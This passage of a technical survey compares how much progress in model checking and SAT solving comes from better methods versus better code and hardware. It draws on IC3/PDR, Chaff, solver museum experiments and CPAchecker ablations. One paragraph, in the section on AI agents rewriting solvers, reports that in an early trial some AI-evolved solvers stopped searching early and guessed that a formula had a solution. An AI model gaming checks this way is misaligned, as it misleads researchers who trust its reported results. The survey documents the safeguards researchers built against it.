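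- The counter starts at 0, whose successor is 1. With a bound of one step, the interpolant must include 1 and exclude 7. One possibility is "the top bit is 0", which covers 0 to 3.
- The successors of 0 to 3 are 1 to 4. The next interpolant might be "the top two bits aren't both 1", which covers 0 to 5.
- The successors of 0 to 5 are all in that set already, so the property holds.

The interpolant could also have been "the three bits aren't all 1", which includes 6. The checker would then have raised a false alarm when it found a step from 6 to 7, and would have had to restart with a longer bound. With a bound of two steps, the interpolant must also exclude any state that leads to 7, which rules out 6.

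McMillan's first version of interpolation-based model checking, which he never published, took interpolants between all the steps of one long formula. Citing a private conversation with him, Een, Mishchenko and Brayton write in *Efficient Implementation of Property Directed Reachability* that it was less effective than the published loop. They suggest that feeding each interpolant back in as the new starting point forces the solver to generalise. If so, the advance came from changing the algorithm while using the same kind of SAT solver. Welp and Kuehlmann write that researchers considered interpolation the best algorithm for hardware model checking for almost a decade.

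### IC3 and its second implementation

Aaron Bradley published the next major method in 2010, with an implementation called IC3. The method never builds a formula that covers more than one step. On the counter, it starts from the bad value 7 and finds that only 6 leads there, so it tries to show that the counter can't reach 6. Nothing leads to 6, so the attempt succeeds immediately.

IC3 then tries to generalize the fact. In binary, 6 is 110. Ignoring the last bit gives the pair 110 and 111, which are 6 and 7. No state outside this pair leads into it, so IC3 can exclude both states with the single fact that the top two bits are never both 1, which proves the property. Ignoring the middle bit as well would give the group 4 to 7, but the counter enters that group from 3.

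On larger circuits many facts hold only for a limited number of steps, so IC3 keeps a list of facts Rₖ that are true of every state reachable in at most k steps. To exclude a set of states s from Rₖ, it gives the SAT solver this query:

Rₖ₋₁ and (not s) and step and s′

Here s′ means that the next state is in s. A solution is a state outside s that satisfies the facts in Rₖ₋₁ and leads into s. If one exists, IC3 has to exclude that state one step earlier. If none exists, IC3 shortens the description of s as far as it can and adds "not s" to the list. The proof is complete when two neighbouring lists become identical. Bradley's insight was to include "not s" in the query. Without it, the step from 6 to 7 would count as a way into the pair, and IC3 couldn't have excluded both values with one fact.

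IC3 took third place in the 2010 Hardware Model Checking Competition, narrowly behind two mature systems that each combined several carefully tuned methods. Een and colleagues then wrote their own version, named the method *property directed reachability* (PDR) and published detailed pseudocode. Their most important change was to use *ternary simulation*, in which each variable can be 0, 1 or unknown. When the solver finds a state that leads into the set of states s, it gives a value for every variable, including those that aren't needed to reach s. The new program replaces one value at a time with "unknown" and simulates one step of the circuit. If the next state is still certain to be in s, the program drops that variable, which doubles the number of states it can exclude together.

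They tested the programs on 274 hard problems from industrial partners, with a limit of 10 minutes each.

| Program | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| PDR | 38 |
| PDR with an extra technique from IC3 for shortening facts | 37 |
| Bradley's IC3 | 21 |
| PDR without ternary simulation | 11 |
| Interpolation | 11 |

PDR, a reimplementation of IC3, solved almost twice as many problems as the original, though IC3 solved four that PDR did not. The paper is titled "Efficient Implementation of Property Directed Reachability", but much of the gain came from a better method, ternary simulation. It changes which queries the program sends to the solver, so it would also help a slower implementation.

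Without ternary simulation, the new program only tied with interpolation. Bradley's IC3 also lacked ternary simulation, but partly made up for this with other techniques, such as removing several variables with one query. A competent programmer who implemented only the central idea could therefore have concluded that it was no better than interpolation. Johnson's warning about leaving out a method's "tricks" applies here.

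The size of the advance also looks different on the two groups of benchmarks. On the public problems from the 2010 competition, PDR solved 723 and interpolation 656, a lead of only 10%. Most of that lead came from problems where the property was true (420 against 362). On the industrial problems, interpolation solved three that neither IC3 nor PDR could. *Interpolating Property Directed Reachability* (Vizel and Gurfinkel, 2014) treats interpolation and PDR as having different strengths and combines them.

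Even so, there is strong evidence that IC3 replaced interpolation as the best method because the method itself was better, not because its code was. Researchers had been improving interpolation for seven years, so any advantage from mature code would have favored interpolation, yet two separately written IC3 programs still beat it.

The second implementation did overturn some beliefs about why IC3 worked. Bradley's program used variables' recent activity to decide the order in which to try removing them. Een and colleagues reversed the order, which should have been the worst choice, and saw no difference. Leaving "not s" out of the query, by contrast, reduced the number of public problems solved from 723 to 704, so Bradley's insight helped but was not essential. They also switched off the step that copies facts from each list to the next. The program then performed very badly unless it had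 another way to delete unneeded facts, in which case it did almost as well as before. Much of the benefit of copying apparently came from deleting those facts along the way.

### A solver built for IC3

Improving the code of IC3's SAT solver initially helped only a little. Een and colleagues modified their solver to work only on the parts of the circuit relevant to each query, and the number of public problems solved rose from 723 to 728. More recent work has taken this idea much further.

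rIC3 is a model checker in the Rust programming language that runs IC3 alongside bounded model checking and related methods. Su (2025), in *The rIC3 Hardware Model Checker*, describes its SAT solver, GipSAT, which the developers wrote specifically for IC3's queries. A SAT solver normally ranks variables by a score and has to keep the ranking up to date. GipSAT groups the variables into a few buckets by score, so each update takes constant time.

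GipSAT also removes temporary conditions directly, without restarting the solver. The "not s" in an IC3 query applies only to that query, but most solvers have no simple way to delete it afterwards. Een and colleagues had to disable each old condition with an extra variable and restart the solver when more than half of its variables had become useless.

*Deeply Optimizing the SAT Solver for the IC3 Algorithm* (2025) measures the effect by running rIC3 with four solvers on the problems from two competitions. The time ratio is a geometric mean, and PAR-2 is the average time, counting each unsolved problem as twice the time limit.

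| Solver inside rIC3 | Problems solved | Time relative to GipSAT | PAR-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GipSAT | 392 | 1.0 | 2,844 |
| MiniSat 2.2.0 | 369 | 3.6 | 3,141 |
| CryptoMiniSat | 364 | 4.8 | 3,216 |
| CaDiCaL | 366 | 6.0 | 3,189 |

This comparison is about as close as the history of model checking comes to measuring the effect of code and data structures with the method held fixed. A solver 3.6 times faster than MiniSat solved 6% more problems, because the remaining problems often needed a much larger speedup. CaDiCaL has ranked highly in recent SAT competitions, but here it was slower than the much older MiniSat. This may be because IC3 sends its solver many queries, most of them easy, so a solver that excels at single hard formulas may spend too long on overhead.

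rIC3 has done very well in competition. Preiner, Froleyks and Biere (2025), in *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025 (13th Edition)*, list thirteen editions since 2007. In 2024, rIC3 won two of the three tracks. Biere (2025), in *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025*, adds that it outperformed ABC, the previous leader, even though rIC3 had to produce certificates for its answers and ABC did not. Su's description of the software, *rIC3 Hardware Model Checker*, claims first place in the same two tracks in 2025.

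These wins are probably not all due to GipSAT, because rIC3 also includes changes to the method itself. It has newer techniques for generalising facts, and it can learn facts about signals inside the circuit as well as about state variables. In 2011, Een and colleagues had named the restriction to state variables as a possible weakness of the method. The medals don't show how much of rIC3's lead comes from these changes.

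A ranking can also change without any change to a program. The HWMCC (2024) organisers initially ranked the checker fric3 last in the bit-level track. They then found a problem with how their computers had run it, repeated the run with the same submission, and awarded it third place.

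## How SAT solving became faster, and how much of it was hardware

Model checkers that call SAT solvers became faster partly because the solvers did. The solvers gained speed from new methods, better code and faster computers. Researchers can estimate some of these contributions by rerunning old solvers, because SAT solvers have shared a file format since 1993. A solver from 2003 can therefore read a formula from 2020.

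### Learning from dead ends

A SAT formula is a list of *clauses*. Each clause joins *literals* with "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. A solution must make every clause true. In the early 1990s, the leading complete solvers set one variable at a time and then carried out *propagation*, which finds literals that must be true because every other literal in their clause is false. When propagation forced a variable to be both true and false, the solver went back and tried another value.

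*Conflict-driven clause learning*, which the solver GRASP introduced in 1996, adds a new clause after each such conflict. Suppose a formula includes these two clauses:

(not a or not x or y) and (not a or not x or not y)

The solver sets a to true, then sets 20 unrelated variables, then sets x to true. The first clause forces y to be true and the second forces y to be false. The solver finds that a and x alone caused the conflict, and adds the clause "not a or not x". From then on, setting a to true forces x to be false. Without the new clause, the solver might reach the same conflict for each of the million or so combinations of the unrelated variables.

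### Chaff: two watched literals and a cheap branching rule

Moskewicz, Madigan and colleagues (2001) kept GRASP's kind of learning in *Chaff* and made the rest of the solver much faster. They write that on most problems, solvers spent more than 90% of their time on propagation, and that the main bottleneck was memory access.

To propagate, Chaff *watches* two non-false literals in each clause. As long as neither becomes false, the clause can't force anything, so Chaff doesn't check it. The obvious alternative is to count the false literals in each clause, but then the solver has to update a clause every time one of its literals becomes false, and again when it backtracks.

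If Chaff is watching a and b in the clause (a or b or c or d or e), it does nothing when c and d become false. If a then becomes false, Chaff visits the clause and watches e instead. If b also becomes false, Chaff visits the clause again and finds no replacement, so e must be true. Chaff has visited the clause twice, whereas the counting method would have updated its counters four times. Backtracking over the four assignments would take another four counter updates, but no updates to the watched literals.

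Watching two literals helps more with longer clauses. If literals become false in random order, a 100-literal clause needs 99 updates before it forces its last literal, but only about 8 visits on average if the solver watches two literals. Each visit takes longer than an update, since Chaff may have to search the clause for another literal to watch.

Chaff's branching rule, VSIDS, also takes little computation. Every literal has a score, which goes up by one whenever the solver adds a clause containing it. Chaff branches on the unassigned literal with the highest score. It periodically divides all the scores by a constant, so literals from recent conflicts count for more. Moskewicz and colleagues report that the rule made Chaff about ten times faster on the hardest problems without slowing it down on easier ones.

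Moskewicz and colleagues compared Chaff with two other solvers, GRASP and SATO, trying two settings for each rival and reporting the better. The three were about equally fast on many older benchmarks, but differed widely on formulas from microprocessor verification. Chaff solved one set of 100 such formulas in a total of 457 seconds. SATO, allowed up to 1,000 seconds per formula, failed on 32 of the first 41. They claim a speedup of one to two orders of magnitude on difficult problems.

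They attribute it to "efficient engineering" rather than cleverer learning. That description fits watched literals fairly well, since they change how the solver finds forced values but not which values are forced. They can still change which conflict the solver finds first, and so which clause it learns. The description fits VSIDS less well, because a new branching rule produces a different search tree even in a slow prototype.

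The two ideas also depend on each other. A popular older rule chose the literal that appeared most often in clauses not yet satisfied. To apply it, a solver has to keep the records of satisfied clauses that watched literals otherwise make unnecessary. VSIDS uses only the scores, so Chaff can skip most clauses. A researcher who added watched literals to a solver with the old rule would probably have seen a much smaller gain, and might have concluded that watched literals were a minor coding trick.

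Moskewicz and colleagues, like Johnson, did not trust counts alone. They judged branching rules by running time, because a rule that needs fewer decisions may cause more propagation after each one.

### Old solvers on new computers

Computers also became much faster over these years. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compares progress in hardware with progress in solvers by running old solvers on a new computer and new solvers on an old one. The old computer was a 1999 Pentium III running at 467 MHz, and the new one was a 2019 server running at 2.6 GHz. Both had a modern operating system. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 MB of memory for each of 200 instances, which came mostly from competitions in 2009 and 2012.

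The revised version of 2021 gives these results:

| Solver | Solved on 1999 computer | Solved on 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Jerusat (2003) | 38 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 43 | 96 |
| Forklift (2003) | 43 | 105 |
| *Average of old solvers* | *41* | *91* |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 72 | 187 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 100 | 184 |
| Glucose (2016) | 105 | 188 |
| *Average of new solvers* | *92* | *186* |

The two teams performed almost equally. New solvers on the old computer solved 92 instances on average, and old solvers on the new computer solved 91. The best solver on each team solved 105. If an instance counts as solved when any of a team's three solvers succeeds, the old solvers on the new computer solved 134 and the new solvers on the old computer solved 124. Fichte and colleagues conclude that progress in algorithms has mattered at least as much as progress in hardware, though "about as much"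 would describe their numbers better.

Sixteen years of better software raised the average by 51 instances on the old computer, and twenty years of better hardware raised it by 49 with the old solvers. Together they raised it by 145, far more than the sum, because the new computer added 94 instances with the new solvers. Hardware's share of the progress therefore depends on which solvers are used to measure it.

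Donald Knuth's solvers show this interaction more clearly. He implemented methods from several periods in one uniform style, without hardware tricks. His solver without clause learning solved 6 instances on both the old and the new computer, while his solver with clause learning solved 30 on the old one and 98 on the new one. The remaining instances were apparently too hard for the weaker method even on a much faster computer. Because Knuth wrote both solvers, the results are also good evidence that the method itself matters.

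The ranking of the new solvers also depended on the computer. MapleSat19 won the 2019 competition and was almost level with Glucose on the 2019 computer, but on the 1999 computer it solved 33 fewer instances. Fichte and colleagues have no firm explanation, but suspect that MapleSat19's data structures and settings suit modern processors with large caches.

Several choices in the set-up could have affected the result. Solver developers have often used this set of instances for tuning, which helps the newer solvers. The solvers ran on only one processor core, so the experiment ignores a large part of the progress in hardware. Although the experiment can separate the effects of software and hardware, "algorithm" here covers every change in the software, including better code, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from better methods rather than better implementation.

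More seriously, the first version didn't check whether the solvers' answers were correct. Its team of old solvers included GRASP and zChaff, a version of Chaff. Armin Biere and others found that both declared a formula satisfiable when it has no solution. zChaff did so in under 0.1 seconds, without making any decisions, and a contest that only counts answers would have credited it with solving the formula.

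For the revision, Fichte and colleagues checked the answers and replaced both solvers with Forklift and Jerusat, which together did better. The new solvers' average lead shrank from 14 instances to 2, even though the revision also ran the new computer at a lower clock speed. The choice of which three of the many old solvers to include evidently mattered more than the difference the experiment was meant to measure.

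### Thirty years of winners on one computer

*The SAT Museum* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023) instead held the hardware fixed. It ran 24 solvers from 1992 to 2022, most of them competition winners, on one type of computer from 2016. Each solver had 5,000 seconds per instance on six sets of competition instances.

Getting the old programs to run took a lot of work. Many links to the code were dead, and some authors had to search their old computers for it. Modern compilers rejected some C++ that older ones had accepted. Several solvers gave wrong answers because their input parsers had fixed limits, and zChaff gave wrong answers because it wasn't written for 64-bit machines. The 1992 winner, Boehm1, couldn't read the standard file format or handle more than 1,000 variables. After the repairs, no two solvers contradicted each other on any instance. The repairs changed only the implementations,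 but without them the comparison would have been little use for judging the methods.

The newer solvers did better on every set. The table shows how each year's winner ranked among the 24 solvers on that year's instances.

| Year of instances | Number | Best solver | Rank of that year's winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100 | MapleSAT version of 2019 | Limmat, 22nd |
| 2011 | 300 | Kissat version of 2022 | Glucose, 10th |
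| 2019 | 400 | Kissat (2020) | MapleSAT version of 2019, 4th |
| 2020 | 400 | Kissat version of 2022 | Kissat (2020), 3rd |
| 2021 | 400 | Kissat version of 2022 | Kissat version of 2021, 2nd |
| 2022 | 400 | Kissat version of 2021 | Kissat version of 2022, 2nd |

Developers test their solvers on instances from past competitions, so newer solvers have an advantage on most of these sets. The 2022 instances are the best check, since none of the developers had seen them when writing their solvers. On those instances, the solvers still rank nearly in order of year, and every solver from 2016 or later ranks above every earlier one. But the 2021 version of Kissat beat the 2022 winner, so a one-place lead between solvers from neighbouring years means little.

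Biere and colleagues wrote partly in reply to Karem Sakallah and João Marques-Silva, two prominent SAT researchers who had argued that there had been no major breakthrough in performance for almost two decades. Laurent Simon had also suggested that recent competitions choose instances in a way that favours newer solvers. The newer solvers also win on the 2011 set, which counters Simon's suggestion.

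The answer to the other two questions depends on what counts as a breakthrough. The museum's results show slow improvement in most years and two larger jumps. One came around 2005, when solvers began to simplify the formula before searching. That year's winner combined such a simplifier with the solver MiniSat and clearly beat MiniSat alone, so the simplifier probably accounts for most of the improvement. The other came between 2016 and 2020, depending on the instances. Biere and colleagues link it to stronger simplification and to *local search*, which starts from a complete assignment and changes one variable at a time. Solvers have kept improving, but no later advance has changed the field as much as clause learning and Chaff did.

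This speedup also doesn't carry over to every use of a solver. Kochemazov, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva used solvers for long series of related queries and found that the competition winners from 2016 to 2020 were no better than MiniSat on most families of one kind of optimisation problem. Similarly, the model checker rIC3 solved slightly more problems with MiniSat than with the much newer CaDiCaL.

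*The SAT Museum* was written by people who have all entered or helped to run the competition, and it acknowledges their interest in showing that the competition works. It doesn't try to separate the effects of algorithms, heuristics and code. The computer it used is also much closer in age to the newer solvers, and MapleSat19's poor result on the Pentium suggests that this helps those solvers somewhat.

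### Mixed-integer programming

Some neural network verifiers, including MIPVerify and Venus, use a different kind of solver, one for *mixed-integer programming*, which is linear programming in which some variables must be whole numbers. A verifier can describe a ReLU with a variable that is 1 when the unit's input is positive and 0 when it is negative, and the solver then does the search.

Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, estimate that better software made mixed-integer programming solvers about 50 times faster over the two decades and better hardware about 20 times faster, for a total speedup of about 1,000. For ordinary linear programs, they estimate that better software made solvers only about 9 times faster. These averages hide very large differences between instances. They also understate the progress in software,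 because there are many instances that new solvers finish in seconds and old ones can't solve in any reasonable time.

The figures don't contradict the near-draw in SAT solving, because they are ratios of running times and the Time Leap Challenge counted solved instances. They do matter for comparing verifiers, because if two verifiers call releases of the same solver that are several years apart, part of the difference in their speed comes from the solver developers' work.

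### AI agents that rewrite solvers

Since 2025, AI systems have also begun to improve SAT solvers. *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025) used a language model to search for better heuristics for ModSAT, which has a simpler structure than leading solvers such as Kissat and CaDiCaL. The paper describes the code of those two solvers as too complex for language models to modify effectively. It reports substantial improvements over both, and also compares its system with tuned versions of them, which makes the test considerably fairer.

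In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude models the complete code of five solvers from the 2024 competition, several of them based on Kissat. In each of 70 rounds, the models planned a change and edited the code, and the new solver ran on all 400 instances from 2024. The results guided the next round.

The changes ranged from heuristics to low-level code. Some let the solver adjust its own settings during a run, for example by putting more effort into shortening clauses when this had recently helped. Others exploited symmetries in the formula. One compressed the solver's lists of watched literals so that more of them fit in the processor's cache. Chaff had addressed the same cache bottleneck in 2001.

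Each new solver had to pass a test on simple formulas before the full run. It then had to give correct answers on harder ones, with a program checking every solution and every proof that no solution exists. These checks were necessary because, in an early trial without the researchers' written rules, 7 of 20 rounds failed and another 8 made the solver much slower. In some of the failed rounds, the solver stopped searching early and guessed that the formula had a solution.

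The gains held on instances the models hadn't used. On the 2025 competition's instances, the three best evolved solvers solved 347, 345 and 344, while the 2025 winner solved 334 and the runner-up 331. Yu and colleagues ran all five on the same hardware. It was evidently faster than the competition's hardware, because the winner had solved only 327 in the competition and the runner-up 321. The change of hardware therefore added 7 to 10 instances, not much less than the evolved solvers' lead of 10 to 13 over the winner. That lead would also be somewhat inflated if the researchers picked their three solvers using the 2025 results.

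*The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) guards against this better. Its agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, writes solvers for one kind of formula. The agent sees 80% of the instances, and a separate server tests its solvers on the other 20% without returning the results. A solver can't score well on the hidden instances by memorising answers, but its score doesn't show how it would perform on other kinds of formula.

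Yu and colleagues report a total cost of under $20,000, mostly for computing time. The process was less autonomous than their title implies. The agents often struggled when left alone, so the researchers fixed errors and, in later rounds, suggested higher-level ideas. The code grew by more than 10,000 lines, and its parts depended on each other so heavily that the researchers did not isolate the effect of any single change.

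## Comparing two methods inside one implementation

The main remedy for unequal code is to build both methods into one program, so that they share a parser, a solver and data structures, and then to change one thing at a time:

1. Implement both methods in one framework and express their differences as settings.
2. Check each version against the best separate program for that method. If the framework's version is much worse, the comparison is poor evidence about the method.
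3. Choose instances that both methods can handle, and give every run the same time, memory and processor cores.
4. Change one setting and leave the rest alone.
5. Record the running time, the number of instances solved and at least one count of work, such as subproblems or solver calls.
6. Compare the count with the time. If the count falls but the time doesn't, each step probably takes longer. If the time falls and the count stays the same, the change made each step quicker, as better code does.
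7. Repeat the test with other features switched on or off and, if possible, in a second framework.

An easier alternative is for separate tools to share only an input format. In *Program Verification as SMT*, Bjørner, McMillan and Rybalchenko (2012) proposed a common logical format for verification problems, partly so that differences in how tools model a programming language would not affect comparisons of their algorithms. Tools that read the same format can still have very different solvers and data structures.

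### Four methods in CPAchecker

*A Unifying View on SMT-Based Software Verification* (Beyer, Dangl and Wendler, 2018) compared four ways of verifying C programs inside CPAchecker, an open-source framework. It illustrates the methods with a short loop in which the variables x and y start at 0 and each round adds 1 to both, until x reaches 2. The property to verify is that x and y are equal after every round.

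- *Bounded model checking* unrolls the loop. After two rounds it finds that the loop can't continue, so it has covered every case.
- *k-induction* shows that if x equals y before a round, they are still equal afterwards. This proof would work even if the loop could run forever.
- *Predicate abstraction* ignores the exact values and tracks only whether chosen facts hold, such as "x = y". If the facts are too weak to rule out an impossible error path, it adds more. This is called a *refinement*.
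- *Impact* also works by refinement, but it attaches interpolants directly to points in the program and skips the computation of which facts hold.

All four methods used the same parser, solver and logical theories. But predicate abstraction and Impact differed in three settings, including how they stored their facts, so comparing them doesn't quite isolate the effect of a single change.

Each method had 15 minutes of processor time and two cores for each of 5,287 tasks from the 2017 software verification competition. The average times cover only the tasks that each method solved.

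| Method | Proofs | Bugs found | Average processor time | Average elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded model checking | 666 | 377 | 20 s | 17 s |
| k-induction | 2,237 | 363 | 47 s | 24 s |
| Predicate abstraction | 2,169 | 337 | 40 s | 34 s |
| Impact | 2,143 | 356 | 39 s | 34 s |

The last three methods differ by only about 4% in total tasks solved. If separate groups had written them as separate tools, differences in code could easily have hidden or reversed a gap that small.

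Profiling inside the framework also explains the near-tie between predicate abstraction and Impact. Predicate abstraction spent an average of 23 seconds working out which facts held. Impact spent 9 seconds on interpolation, but another 12 on extra checks of whether it had already covered a state.

On individual tasks, the two methods can still differ greatly. Predicate abstraction solved one task in 65 seconds with 10 refinements, while Impact ran out of time after 165 refinements. Impact solved another task in 190 seconds with 9 refinements, while predicate abstraction ran out of time after 4 refinements. On the first task, refinements took about as long in both methods, but predicate abstraction needed far fewer. On the second, each predicate abstraction refinement took about ten times as long as an Impact refinement. Neither the number of refinements nor the time per refinement alone would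 have predicted both results.

The ranking also changed with the type of program, and Beyer and colleagues conclude that there is "no clear winner". k-induction did much better than the other methods on programs that behave like large state machines, but worse than predicate abstraction and Impact on Linux device drivers. They attribute both results largely to the component that supplies k-induction with extra facts about the loop. This component tracks ranges of numbers, which helps with state machines but not with the pointers and complex data structures in drivers. The experiment therefore tested k-induction together with one source of facts, and a different source might have changed its rank.

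### Hardware methods in the same framework

Once a framework exists, adding another method takes less work. In *Interpolation and SAT-Based Model Checking Revisited*, Beyer, Lee and Wendler (2022) added McMillan's 2003 interpolation method to CPAchecker. Hardware checkers had used the method for almost twenty years, but nobody had applied it to software. McMillan had doubted that solvers could handle a formula for an entire unrolled program. By 2022 they could, so the same experiment with an older solver might have given a much worse result.

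The researchers compared six methods on 6,024 tasks, again with 15 minutes each. They left out other verifiers to avoid differences in parsers, libraries and solvers.

| Method in CPAchecker | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| k-induction | 3,157 |
| Interpolation | 2,766 |
| Impact | 2,413 |
| Bounded model checking | 2,388 |
| Predicate abstraction | 2,346 |
| PDR | 1,599 |

To find out why interpolation beat Impact, they counted how often each method requested interpolants from the solver. Both methods proved the same 382 bug-free state-machine tasks, and interpolation made fewer requests on 354 of them. It also usually spent less total time on these requests. This supports Een and colleagues' earlier suggestion, made for circuits, that feeding interpolants back in helps the method generalise.

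PDR's last place is surprising, because PDR easily beat interpolation on hard industrial circuits. PDR may be less suited to software, but CPAchecker's PDR also shares less code with the other methods than they share with each other. It uses one of several published adaptations of PDR to software, and another might do better. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence about interpolation and Impact than about PDR.

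CPAchecker has since gained more hardware-verification methods. *Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* (2024), a user guide, lists three algorithms that combine bounded model checking with interpolation, including McMillan's.

### Switching features off

A researcher can also measure how much one feature contributes by running an *ablation*, which switches that feature off and leaves the rest of the program unchanged. Katebi, Sakallah and Marques-Silva (2011) did this with MiniSAT in *Empirical Study of the Anatomy of Modern SAT Solvers*. They chose 1,000 formulas from 12 application areas and made ten versions of each by shuffling its variables and clauses, so that a lucky ordering would matter less. They limited each run to 1,000 seconds.

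| Version of MiniSAT | Runs solved, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| All features on | 9,068 |
| No restarts | 8,653 |
| Counters in place of watched literals | 8,409 |
| Older branching rule in place of VSIDS | 6,932 |
| No clause learning | 4,837 |

Clause learning clearly mattered most, but its importance varied between applications. Without it, MiniSAT still solved 965 of 1,000 runs on circuit-testing formulas, but only 19 of 300 on bioinformatics formulas, compared with 150 with learning on. A *restart* abandons the current choices and begins the search again while keeping the learned clauses. On term-rewriting formulas, restarts reduced the number of solved runs from 446 to 420.

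The switches do not isolate individual features as well as the table suggests. The version without clause learning also lost the ability to jump back over several choices at once, so the drop reflects the loss of both features. It still analysed every conflict, because VSIDS needs the analysis to update its scores, and then discarded the resulting clause. A solver designed without learning could have avoided this work.

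A version of MiniSAT that chose its variables completely at random solved 7,325 runs, 393 more than the version with the older branching rule, DLIS. Katebi and colleagues have no explanation for this. DLIS may have made worse choices, or keeping the extra records it needs may have slowed the solver. The number of conflicts per solved formula would have helped to distinguish these two possibilities.

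Switching off one feature at a time also can't show how features interact. *Circuit-Based Program Verification* (Chien, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Its verifier, CPV, translates C programs into circuits and passes them to hardware model checkers. CPV can encode each step of a program with either a *relational* encoding, which states a condition linking old and new values, or a *functional* encoding, which computes the new values from the old ones. The researchers ran the checker ABC's version of PDR on 1,167 tasks under both encodings, with and without simplifying the circuit first.

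| Encoding | Solved without simplification | Solved with simplification |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | 696 | 682 |
| Functional | 794 | 856 |

An ablation with only the relational encoding would have found that simplification reduces the number of solved tasks by 14, whereas with the functional encoding it increases the number by 62. The functional encoding adds 98 solved tasks without simplification and 174 with it, so no single number describes either feature's contribution. Testing all four combinations of two features is easy, but ten features have 1,024 combinations, so researchers usually have to judge which pairs are likely to interact and test those.

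### Neural network verifiers as one loop

*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) showed that several existing neural network verifiers were special cases of branch and bound, although they came from different research traditions and looked like unrelated algorithms.

It treats verification as a search for a minimum. In the small network described earlier, the output y is the absolute value of x, x lies in [-1, 1], and the property is that y is at most 1.5. The property holds exactly when the minimum of 1.5 − y is at least 0. Any allowed input gives an upper bound on this minimum. For example, x = 1 gives 0.5. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −0.5 at first, and 0.5 after the split at x = 0. The bounds then meet, so the minimum is 0.5 and the property holds.

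A rough search is good enough for the upper bound, because any input it tries gives a valid one. The lower bound needs more care because it has to hold for the whole piece, and a tighter one lets the verifier discard more pieces.

Describing verifiers this way lets us compare their parts instead of whole programs. Suppose one verifier splits inputs and computes loose bounds, and another splits ReLUs and computes tight bounds. Racing them tests only two of the four combinations, and the best combination may be one that nobody has built. We also can't tell from the race whether the winner won because of its splitting or its bounds.

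Recasting the verifiers as branch and bound changed which methods performed best. A longer follow-up, *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2019), proposed a family of branch-and-bound algorithms that contains the earlier verifiers as special cases. It reports that one algorithm in this family, which uses a strategy for branching on ReLUs, succeeded on convolutional networks with many inputs, where previous methods often failed. These results come from the strategy's own designers, but later verifiers have kept the same branch-and-bound loop.

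Researchers have often changed several parts of a branch-and-bound verifier at once. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) describes a verifier that processes pieces in batches on a GPU, combines bound propagation with optimisation to compute the bounds, and splits on ReLUs. Comparing its total time with an older verifier's wouldn't show how much each of these choices contributed to the difference.

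### Counting work instead of time

Counts make such comparisons less sensitive to the quality of the code. Each kind of count leaves something out.

| Count | Good for comparing | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Subproblems | Splitting rules and tightness of bounds | The work on each subproblem |
| Solver calls | How much a method gains from each answer | The difficulty of each call |
| Arithmetic operations | The work inside each step | Delays from memory, and how much can run in parallel |

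A layer that connects 300 units to 300 others has 90,000 weights. Interval arithmetic multiplies each weight by a lower and an upper bound, which takes 180,000 multiplications. A method that keeps two linear bounds for every unit, each in terms of 300 inputs, needs about 54 million, or 300 times as many. It needs fewer operations overall only if its tighter bounds reduce the number of subproblems by more than a factor of 300. It may be faster even with a smaller reduction, because GPUs do large matrix multiplications very efficiently.

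A count, such as the number of solver calls, is independent of the machine only if the steps the verifier takes are too. CPAchecker's k-induction doesn't fully meet this condition, because a parallel process searches for extra facts while the main process runs, and the main process immediately retries its proof whenever the search yields a stronger fact. On a machine where the parallel process runs relatively faster, the number of solver calls can change even though the code is the same.

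Batching can also affect the number of subproblems a verifier processes. When the property is false, a verifier that takes one subproblem at a time may find a counterexample early, while one that takes a thousand at a time also processes the other 999 in the batch. The order doesn't matter if the property holds and the splitting rule is fixed, because the verifier has to settle every subproblem.

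Counting can also mislead when a program moves work out of the part being counted. On the 647 tasks that ABC solved in all four of the CPV configurations above, simplification reduced the median circuit under the functional encoding from 6,784 gates to none, but the median running time rose from 0.10 to 0.29 seconds. The simplifier calls a solver itself, and on more than half of the tasks it left PDR nothing to do. Someone who counted only gates, or timed only PDR, would have wrongly reported a large speedup.

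*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) instead scores a proof on both the computation it requires and the strength of its result. Each proof shows that a small transformer, trained to output the largest number in a list, has at least a certain accuracy. Running the network on every possible list gives the exact accuracy, but for lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, that takes 64^4 runs, or almost 17 million. A proof based on an explanation of how the network finds the largest number can treat many lists together, but it usually guarantees a lower accuracy.

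One proof clearly beats another only if it is at least as good on both the accuracy it proves and the number of operations it takes, and better on one of them. If one proves 95% accuracy with a billion operations and another proves 60% with a million, neither clearly beats the other, and the choice depends on how much the extra 35 percentage points are worth. The same test works for verifiers that get tighter bounds by doing more computation, and it doesn't require optimised code.

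The experiments gave preliminary evidence that a better understanding of the network leads to proofs that need less computation. They also showed that the tightness of the bound could serve as a measure of how faithful an explanation was. But the networks were one-layer and attention-only, and the explanations could shorten some parts of the proof only a little. The main obstacle was small errors with no apparent structure. A proof has to assume the worst case for each error, and these add up, so a loose bound doesn't necessarily mean the explanation is wrong.

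*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists two later works that use the method, by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). It recommends the method as a general test of explanations, where tight bounds are evidence that an explanation is accurate and efficient proofs are evidence that it is simple.

### When the result depends on the framework

A shared framework removes differences between verification tools by giving every method the same strengths and weaknesses, which can include errors. For example, interpolation raised three false alarms in CPAchecker. Beyer and colleagues attribute them to how the framework encodes programs, and note that other methods in CPAchecker got the same tasks wrong.

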